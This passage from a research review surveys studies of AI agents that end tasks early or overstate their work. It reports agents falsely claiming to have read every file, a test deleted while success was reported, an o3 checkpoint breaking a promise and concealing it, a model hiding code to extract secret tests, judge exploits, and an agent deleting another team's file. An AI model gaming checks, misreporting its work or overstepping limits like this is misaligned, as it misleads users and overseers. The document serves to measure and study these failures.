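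When the researchers used an early version of this check as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks by writing final messages that contained no meaningful answer but confused the judge into accepting them. The check examines only the final message on these tasks, so the exact comparisons that protect other tasks offered little help. The researchers added a second, task-independent check on the message's style, which stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments.

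On 450 hand-labelled runs, the reported version of the full check had 99% precision and 95% recall, compared with 53% and 83% for a judge model that assessed all the actions at once. These runs came from various existing models attempting the benchmark, so even 99% precision on them doesn't guarantee that the check would withstand an agent trained against it for longer.

This exploit is closer to tampering than to an ordinary premature stop, but the user still gets a meaningless message instead of the answer. Yang and colleagues' judge would not have read such a message, but a judge has to read the message when it is the work being judged.

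### Run length and early endings

These studies mostly measure task success, which doesn't distinguish a premature stop from a wrong click. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* also tracks run length during training. On general web tasks, the average number of steps gradually fell as the reward rose. The report attributes this to efficiency, saying that the agent had learned the interfaces and needed to explore them less.

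A similar trend could appear if the agent were learning to stop early and the judge were accepting the results, but two other findings favour the report's explanation. Training raised success from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, both of which check results with scripts. The trained agent also solved more OSWorld tasks with a larger step limit, so it had not simply learned to end every run quickly. It could still have stopped too soon on some tasks while improving on others, and the report does not count such endings. The report also notes that agents often learn to prolong their runs during training, and recommends including a step budget in the reward to prevent this.

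A reward for efficiency can itself encourage early stopping. vivo's reward for a whole run gives equal weight to progress and efficiency:

½ × (sub-goals reached / sub-goals needed) + ½ × (sub-goals needed / steps taken).

Suppose a task has four sub-goals. An agent that reaches all four in 12 steps scores 0.67, while one that reaches two in 4 steps and stops scores 0.75. The unfinished run scores higher even if the judge counts the sub-goals perfectly. vivo also rates individual steps, but it normalises those ratings within each run, so they don't change which run scores higher on average. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* does not say whether its agent learned to stop early for this reason. Training on real phones with this kind of reward raised success on a simpler benchmark from 74.9% to 82.0%, so if the agent did learn to stop early, that did not prevent a substantial overall improvement.

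There are also direct reports of early endings, though without counts. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) states that agents trained with rare rewards often learn to give up on difficult tasks, and adds a penalty for ending early. vivo's example of a recurring failure is an agent that settles on a search after meeting only some of the user's conditions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may reward an agent on a question-answering task before it has produced the correct answer.

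Developers could measure these endings with information they already collect. vivo's agent declares success or failure when it ends a run, so comparing its declarations with a reliable check throughout training would show whether false claims were becoming more common. To identify premature stops, developers would also need to resume a sample of failed runs and see whether the agent could have finished.

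## How agents end their work in recorded runs

Several research groups have recorded how trained models end their runs and compared the recordings with the agents' reports. When agents review large collections of files, they often stop before opening all of them but report a full review. When fixing bugs, however, many agents keep working long after their code is correct.

### File reviews that stop short

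Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced a test called OverclaimBench. They gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security problems, checking 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Each agent had to write a one-page brief and say how it had scoped its review. Every model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

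The researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files, and the agent ended every run itself. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). For each of those runs, a judge model then compared the agent's report with a list of the files the agent had and had not opened.

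| What the report said | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups as misleading, which gives their figure of 80.4%. The figure ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. When the judge assessed runs eight times each, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of runs. This agreement shows that the judge was consistent, not that it was accurate, but many of the false claims are hard to misjudge. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files before advising on a software release, but reported that it had read all 221 and that this was "not a sample". It missed a defect in one of the 46 files it hadn't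 opened.

The omissions are less clear-cut. GPT-5.6-terra left 85 of the same 221 files unopened and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true but could easily lead a reader to think it had read them all. In another run, Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report, saying that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and describing a group of 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

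A reviewer may reasonably search for risky patterns instead of reading everything, so the 67.9% probably includes some runs in which the agent took a sensible shortcut rather than stopping too soon. The false claims are wrong even when the shortcut is sensible. The measure also misses some shallow reading, since in 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines.

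The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, probably in part because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. Agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant text. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. A false claim of full review is harmful because it gives the user no reason to check the work again.

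In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work. Reviews were incomplete in 342 of 600 runs when subagents were prohibited and in 195 of 600 when they were required. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so an agent that left files unread was less likely to say so when subagents were required. But because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46.0% of all runs to 30.5%, and users would have been better off overall.

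These rates come from demanding reviews and shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. The researchers used large collections and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Overselling in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 coding sessions from ordinary use. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The rest came from Transluce's own work.

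Transluce defines overselling as leading a reasonable user to believe that the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. The agent must also have been able to say something accurate instead, such as that it had not run the tests. A judge model looked for the evidence behind each claim in a session. It counted the session as overselling if any claim met the definition, even if the agent later corrected itself.

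In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert. It mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick in its report to the user.

The judge also marked cases as severe if they were flagrant, for example because the agent invented a test result or its reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false, or if they had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A sincere mistake did not count as severe. Overselling of any kind occurred in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. The study's headline figure of around 2% is therefore the severe rate for SWE-chat alone, and the rate across both sources would be about 1%.

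Transluce did not measure laziness because it is hard to prove that an agent neglected something it could have done. The judge also had more difficulty with omissions than with false statements, since finding an omission requires checking the whole session.

### Why the rates differ so much

The two studies seem to disagree about how often agents mislead their users, but they count different things.

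| What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports in OverclaimBench | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Misleading reports in OverclaimBench | All runs | 54.6% |
| Reports with any false or unsupported claim | Work reports sampled from SWE-chat | 37.2% |
| Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The highest rate is about 45 times the lowest. Counting only incomplete reviews, instead of all runs, accounts for a factor of 1.5, and counting only severe overselling, instead of all overselling, accounts for a factor of 19. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from everything else, including the tasks, the models and the treatment of omissions. Advani's rates of false success claims also look high partly because they are shares of failed runs.

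The tasks may explain more of the gap than this arithmetic suggests. Transluce's rules classify a report of steps that never happened as flagrant, so a claim to have read 239 unopened proofs might well count as severe. If many of OverclaimBench's false claims would count as severe, the severity rule explains less of the gap. An agent reviewing hundreds of files has many chances to skip something, whereas a developer in an ordinary session often asks for one change and then tries it out.

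In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges assessed 1,602 runs on real scientific requests, and the rate of overclaiming depended heavily on how many judges had to agree. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, at least two found it in 26.9%, and all three found it in 12.9%. The judges also recorded premature completion in 12.5% of their individual assessments.

The 37.2% in the table comes from Yang and colleagues, who also classified the errors in 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. In 110 of these (32.4%), the agent had claimed to finish something when a required part was missing or a problem remained. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with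 each challenged claim. The sample includes only problems that a user noticed, so it probably underrepresents omissions that nobody spotted.

### Stopping with time left on long tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks that can take hours, such as repairing data pipelines and reproducing experiments. A hidden grader scores each run from 0 to 1 for the parts of the task that work, and a score of 0.95 or higher counts as solved. Of the 660 unsolved runs in the paper's analysis, 518 reached the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working, and 124 ended because the agent stopped.

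Li and colleagues call 14 of those 124 runs false finishes, because the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75 without satisfying the grader. Half were on one legal task, where seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since their scores were so close, the models may all have overlooked a requirement that was hard to notice. The other 110 runs ended with lower scores. Kimi K2.6's averaged 0.11, which looks more like giving up, but a score alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent claimed success or admitted failure.

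The time limit also hides some stopping decisions, since an agent that runs out of time never has to make one. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act on behalf of patients and can take up to 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended when the agent called the finish tool with required work unfinished, and 219 reached the action limit. Almost all of the agents that finished early had started the work, and agents often reported that the case was complete.

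Many of these agents seem to have stopped because they couldn't find a way forward. When the researchers supplied a verified route through each case, Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and Muse Spark 1.2's rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. But a known route also makes a case shorter, so the improvement does not show that getting stuck was the only reason agents stopped.

Agents can stop earlier when the workload is larger. *SkillHorizon* (2026) counted failed final answers in which the agent had completed less than a quarter of its goals and left more than 60% of its allowance unused. These made up 2.4% of failed final answers in the 64K workload band and 47.5% in the 1M band. Some of the unfinished goals may have been blocked, so some of these early endings may have been unavoidable.

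### Agents that keep working after the fix is correct

Stopping late is a separate failure. *Knowing When to Stop* describes over-persistence, in which an agent keeps using its budget or tries unsafe workarounds after the evidence shows that it needs outside help. Agents can also continue after they have finished.

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues at Huawei (2026) measured this in about 6,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They used eight open models and two agent frameworks, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, which carry out a model's commands and return the results.

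The researchers replayed recorded runs. They restored the original code, ran the recorded commands in order without calling the model, and saved the patch after each command. They then ran the hidden tests on every distinct patch and calculated the run's cost up to that point. For newer runs, they saved the patches as the agent worked. The results show when a patch became correct, whether a later edit broke it, and what the agent would have submitted if it had stopped earlier. The final patch matched the original recording in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, though this does not prove that every intermediate patch was reproduced correctly.

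In 60% of mini-SWE-agent runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the study, one of the agent's self-tests passed. The agent then issued 18 more commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. Most of these commands ran more tests, wrote new test scripts or tidied up, and in 80–87% of cases the agent submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, 66% of the cost came after the first passing self-test.

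Telling the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed did not make it stop much sooner, and cut costs by only 8.4%. When the researchers asked the agent at its first passing self-test whether it wanted to submit, it agreed in 6–7% of 439 cases. Of the patches it declined to submit, 61–72% were already correct according to the hidden tests.

*Termination Lag* (2026) reports the same pattern with five models on three benchmarks. In the median solved run, 35–60% of the steps came after the first correct patch, depending on the setting. The agents used these steps mostly to check and explore, but their later edits sometimes broke the fix.

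This is good evidence that current agents don't stop as soon as a test passes, but it doesn't show that premature stops are rare. *Termination Lag* measures the delay only in solved runs, so it excludes runs where the agent stopped with an incomplete fix. The Huawei study used open models, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, and its tasks usually came with tests the agent could run. OverclaimBench mostly used leading commercial models on reviews where the agent had no test to check whether it had covered everything.

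The Huawei recordings also show that further checking often fails to fix a wrong patch. In mini-SWE-agent, 25–34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a wrong patch at that point, but only 2–6% later reached a correct one. These agents kept testing their work and still submitted a wrong answer, which suggests misjudgement more than haste.

### How much an early stop costs

Yang and colleagues used the replays to test rules for ending a run early. One rule submits the patch at the first passing self-test. A more cautious one waits until the tests have passed twice on the same patch. The resulting change in the success rate is

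ΔQ = −r · u · δ.

Here r is the share of runs in which the rule stops the agent, and u is the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed the patch later. The last factor, δ, is the net repair per change, which is the proportion of those changed patches that go from wrong to correct minus the proportion that go from correct to wrong. The recordings are enough to calculate r and u, but calculating δ also requires hidden tests.

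In SWE-agent, the cautious rule stopped 88% of runs. The agent would have changed its patch in 40% of these, with a net repair of 0.08, so stopping early lowered the success rate by 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the loss was 0.3 points, mainly because the agent would have changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, net repair was −0.18, meaning that later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised its success rate by 0.9 points.

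Even a small length penalty could make stopping early worthwhile. In SWE-agent's runs, work after the first passing self-test repaired 24 patches and broke 3. The net gain was 21 successes across about 350 runs, or 0.06 of a full reward per run. If the length penalty for that extra work averaged more than 0.06 per run, stopping at the first passing self-test would give a higher average reward, even with a perfect check.

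In 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the cautious rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered success by 1.0 point. The largest acceptable loss was set in advance at 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval extended beyond that limit. The test therefore could not rule out an unacceptable loss and did not establish non-inferiority. In an earlier analysis, the rule had shown no loss and passed the test, but that analysis had missed some of the agents' edits, and correcting the scoring reversed the result. Stopping at the first passing self-test saved more but reduced success by as much as 3.9 points.

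### Training an agent to stop by rule

Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B to follow the cautious rule without outside help. They cut its recorded runs where the tests had passed twice on the same patch and added a message submitting the work. The training set contained 215 of these stopping examples and 896 examples from earlier points, where the model learned to reproduce its own next step. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so there was no reward to exploit.

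The researchers repeated the training with six random seeds and tested the agents on 256 other tasks. On average, costs fell by 30.0% and success fell by 1.2 points. The saving is again clear, but the change in success ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points across seeds, so they still could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

In another version of the training, fine-tuning without stopping examples saved nothing. When the researchers placed the stopping examples at random earlier commands, the model learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. Even the agents trained on well-placed examples submitted without any passing self-test more often than the original agent did. A few hundred examples can therefore change when an agent stops, and can lead it to stop without the evidence on which the examples were based. Reinforcement learning with a lenient check might have a similar effect,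 but this experiment did not test that.

### What could cause early endings

Recorded runs of trained models can't show why an agent stopped early, because they contain the agent's actions and reports but not the rewards and examples that shaped its behaviour. At least four explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Lenient checks during training | False claims increase when a model trains with a lenient check, but not when the same model trains with a strict one |
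| Sincere misjudgement | Agents are also overconfident when asked for a separate estimate, and telling them what is missing leads them to finish |
| Pressure to save length or cost | Agents stop earlier as the work grows, even with budget to spare, but have no particular reason to hide the gap |
| Imitation of human reports | False claims appear before reinforcement learning begins, whatever check comes later |

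Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could have produced the false claims in OverclaimBench. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries of unfinished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished finishing from claiming to finish. The second explanation doesn't require graders to have accepted any unfinished work. If it is right, false claims should appear mainly on tasks longer or more tedious than those in training. OverclaimBench's large reviews fit both explanations, and the researchers tested neither.

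There is direct evidence that agents misjudge their work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates were most accurate when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs. Smyth and colleagues also describe models that approved a faulty proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the difference. But misjudgement can't easily explain an agent's claim to have read 239 files it never opened, because its own tool calls contradict the claim. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were also about as likely as weaker ones to mislead after an incomplete review.

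Even if agents declare success too early because they are overconfident, lenient checks could have caused that overconfidence. An agent's estimate of its own success is another kind of report, so training that rewards unjustified claims of success could also make these estimates too high. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare the same model's estimates before and after training with a lenient check.

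Pressure to keep runs short or reduce their cost would explain why agents in *SkillHorizon* stopped earlier as workloads grew. It fits less well with the Huawei runs, where agents did so much extra checking, although those agents may have had different training. It also explains early stopping better than it explains false reports. An agent can save just as many steps by admitting that it left half the files unread, so something else must make it claim that it read them all, such as a check that accepts the claim without verifying it.

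Imitation could supply that missing part. Developers usually write "fixed, all tests pass" after they have finished, so a model that learns from their messages may treat those words as the normal way to end a task. None of these studies tests this idea directly, but the stop training shows that imitation alone can teach an agent when to end a run. False claims should already be common before reinforcement learning starts if imitation is the main cause, and should become more common during it if lenient checks are. Distinguishing these cases requires versions of a model saved before and during reinforcement learning, which usually only its developer has.

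## What developers report from inside large training runs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether o3 increasingly did what it expected its grader (the automated process that scores its output) to reward, even when users or OpenAI wanted something else.

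### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues a good score behaves like one that pursues its user's goals as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed to match.

To teach the model the grader's preference, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents written as if a claim were true. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognise it as a test. The researchers first described a fictional world in a few paragraphs. A language model then listed the facts of that world and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The model under study learned to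 predict the text of these documents. The documents describe what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

In early trials, the researchers changed beliefs about one authority at a time, and the results were misleading. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After documents claimed that EU law required a certain coding style, this model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. The researchers therefore gave the grader and a second authority opposite preferences, then trained another copy of the model on the reverse. If R is how often the model shows a behaviour, the gap is

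R(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so a change in the gap during training is better evidence than a single positive gap.

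For o3, the researchers began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style, authorities and direction, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the training run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises in an agent environment, the evaluation most like a coding agent's ordinary work. The researchers don't know why, but suggest the models may have recalled the documents less often there.

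### Keeping a promise or completing the task

Højmark and colleagues then set honesty against task completion. The new documents described tasks that a constraint made impossible to complete honestly. In one version, the grader rewarded agents for secretly breaking the constraint to complete the task, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed the two preferences.

In the main test, the agent has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted file-editing tool. It can then keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. Each figure below comes from about 300 runs.

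| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke promises at about the same rate before and after fine-tuning on documents about a grader that rewards completion, so its rate after fine-tuning is not evidence that those documents taught it to break promises. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. This may be because the late checkpoint already expected its grader to reward completion.

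Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's promise-breaking rate well below its starting level, so promise-breaking did not rise from 40% to 87% during o3's training. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty and promise-keeping more prominent in general, whichever authority they described as wanting honesty. The evidence for reward-seeking is therefore the difference between the two conditions, which was much larger at the late checkpoint.

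In one run the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it could not complete the task honestly. It reasoned, "The grader runs unit tests; they will fail; so the grader would mark fail." It then promised not to use the tool, used it, and did not tell the user. An outcome reward encourages this behavior by giving nothing for an honest failure.

In a second test, where an agent faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. The researchers considered other explanations for the growth in the coding-style gap, such as late checkpoints learning the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found that none adequately explained it.

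### What this implies about lenient checks

The experiment supports the concern that training on completed tasks can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects its grader to reward. But all the o3 checkpoints come from a single training run. The researchers did not train a second o3 with stricter tests, so the results can't show whether lenient checks caused the change. Also, the agent that broke its promise used a forbidden tool to complete the task rather than stopping early.

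Reward-seeking could grow even with a perfect check, since attending to the grader would still help a model score well. How lenient the check is might then affect what a reward-seeking agent does. In the yen example, an agent has a reason to fix the invoices and refund notices if it expects tests of all three files, but not if it expects a test of only the checkout page. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of a model on documents that describe the grader as either thorough or superficial, then counting how often each copy leaves work unfinished.

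Højmark and colleagues also studied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. Learning to exploit tests may therefore make a model follow its grader's preferences even where there is nothing to exploit. However, these comparisons don't include models trained for as long on sound tests, so some of the increase could come from reinforcement learning in general.

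Anthropic has found that a model can also keep track of how easy its training tasks are to exploit. According to Højmark and colleagues, its report on Claude Fable 5 describes internal activity that differed between more and less exploitable tasks, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model used information about the grader to earn reward, but not that it used this information to decide when to stop.

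A model's written reasoning may not reveal any of this. Højmark and colleagues cite another Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In their own tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints both discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. Someone who read only the transcripts might have missed the large difference found in the experiment on promises.

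### An account of agents that stop early

Fu describes coding agents that guess what the evaluation will test, write easy tests of their own and stop when those pass. Fu saw the same pattern in agents that produce office documents and similar work. They guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, delivered something barely adequate when they could have done much better. Fu says the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable.

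Fu reports that a "crude forced loop" helps a lot, as does better data for supervised fine-tuning. A forced loop makes an agent continue after it tries to finish. If the agent then improves its work, it had stopped too early. Fu's account is therefore stronger evidence of early stopping than a low test score, which can also result from a task being too hard.

Fu's account is a case report. It gives no measurements of how often agents stopped early, how much the loop helped or how the problem changed with model size, and it does not compare agents trained with strict and lenient checks. OverclaimBench gives some reason to doubt that larger models are generally worse, since more capable Claude and GPT models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead users after an incomplete review. However, that test measured what agents reported, and an agent can stop early without making a false claim.

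According to Fu, an agent recognises an evaluation, expects a shallow check and does just enough to pass it. Part of the evidence comes from an OpenAI study of the same o3 training run. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, but the share stayed at zero on capability tests. Ordinary coding tasks are more like capability tests, so these figures offer little direct support for Fu's explanation, though the agents could have recognised an evaluation without writing about it.

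Fu also describes a case from an audit by the coding software company Cursor. An agent had to fix a 2019 bug in the command-line tool jq, but its copy of jq already contained the fix. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it inferred that the task was probably an evaluation and went looking for the existing fix instead of working one out. Its guess changed how it worked, although in this case it didn't stop early.

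### What system cards measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a report on the model's training and test results published with its release, describes agentic "laziness" as a tendency to stop work prematurely, give incomplete answers or cut corners. To reduce it, Anthropic trained the model with precise information about how much it had used of its context window, the 200,000 tokens of text it can handle at once. The model learned to wrap up near the limit and to keep reasoning when it had more space. Anthropic states that this and other measures limited laziness effectively, but the card gives no rate of early stopping before or after the change.

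If an agent loses reward for crossing a limit, not knowing how close the limit is adds to c, the penalty for continuing. Telling the agent how much space remains can lower c early in a run, when the limit is still far away. It doesn't change a, the rate at which the check accepts unfinished work, so an agent with plenty of space could still earn more by stopping early.

Anthropic also reviewed the later stages of Haiku 4.5's training. Automated tools summarised the model's behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated each summary for anything surprising or concerning. The review found many cases of excessive tool use, overengineering and hallucination. Excessive tool use is closer to the repeated testing in the Huawei recordings than to early stopping. But a review designed to find surprising behaviour could easily miss an agent that did half a task properly and stopped.

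The card's most relevant numbers come from coding tasks that Anthropic made impossible. The agent keeps trying until it gives up or cheats, and a classifier identifies the cheating. Anthropic ran the test once with minimal instructions and again with a prompt telling the agent not to hard-code answers and to say so if the task is unreasonable.

| Model | Cheated with minimal instructions | Cheated when told not to |
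|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 5% |

Giving up is the right way to end these runs, so it is never premature. An agent that abandons every difficult task would get a perfect score. To tell whether a lower cheating rate reflects better judgement or a greater readiness to quit, Anthropic would also need to measure how often the same model gives up on tasks that are hard but possible. The OSWorld results on infeasible tasks are ambiguous in the same way.

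Later Claude models also cheated on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. An instruction not to cheat reduced Mythos Preview's rate to 20.0% and Opus 4.6's to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a screen, a similar instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Telling an agent not to cheat therefore doesn't reliably make it admit failure.

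The Haiku 4.5 card also reports how often programs written for tests the model could see failed altered versions that Anthropic had hidden. The rate was 3% for Haiku 4.5, 7% for Opus 4.1 and 38% for Haiku 3.5. This is a good way to find hard-coded answers, but it can miss unfinished work. If the visible test checks ¥5,000 on the checkout page and the hidden test checks ¥8,000 there, the one-file yen fix passes both.

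OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against reading too much into good results from its alignment evaluations. A revision six days after publication added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI advises readers to consider such results alongside the remaining failures, the evidence that the model recognises evaluations, and the limits of monitoring. The same caution applies to low cheating rates, particularly if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

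### The December 2026 cheating results

In December 2026, news outlets, including InternetUA in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than their rivals on complex tasks. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests by the AI safety and security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan, however, describes the test as covering "ordinary tasks". The test includes 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

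Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The table shows selected results from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
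| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the leading models may not mean much. The gap between them and the bottom two models is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, which makes them more independent than a developer's own system card, although the company also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

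The ranking may also depend on the test. Højmark and colleagues cite a METR evaluation from earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. GPT-6.2's much lower rates could reflect progress in OpenAI's training, but METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so it's unclear from the two results how much of the difference comes from the models.

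The results reveal little about premature stops. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent in the yen example did none of these things, so a test for them would probably not flag it. Some false claims of completion might count as undermining the goal, but the published rates don't separate them from other kinds of cheating.

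Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test, but its rate of misleading reports in OverclaimBench was 59.0%, the lowest of any model tested there. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the tasks were different and the OverclaimBench figure excludes complete reviews. Still, an agent that rarely tampers with a check can often leave work undone without telling the user. To find out whether the newest models also stop early less often, developers would have to give them long tasks, record what they leave unfinished, and compare that record with the models' reports.

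## Making the check harder to satisfy without finishing

Developers can encourage agents to finish by lowering *a*, the share of unfinished work that the check accepts. If the change also lowers *t*, the share of correct work that the check accepts, some of the benefit disappears.

### More tests, and the correct work they reject

Adding tests is the obvious way to lower a check's false-acceptance rate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added tests to a large collection of competitive-programming problems before training models to write faster code. The original tests had a false-acceptance rate above 5% for 81 of 257 sampled problems.

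The researchers had a model write ten programs per problem to generate test inputs. The expected outputs came from human solutions that had passed the original tests. The researchers kept a set of 15 new tests only if at least two of these solutions agreed on every output.

A supposedly correct solution sometimes fails a new test. The solution may be wrong, the test may break the problem's rules, or the problem may allow several right answers. Throwing out every doubtful problem would leave mostly easy ones whose original tests were already adequate, so Chambon and colleagues had to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

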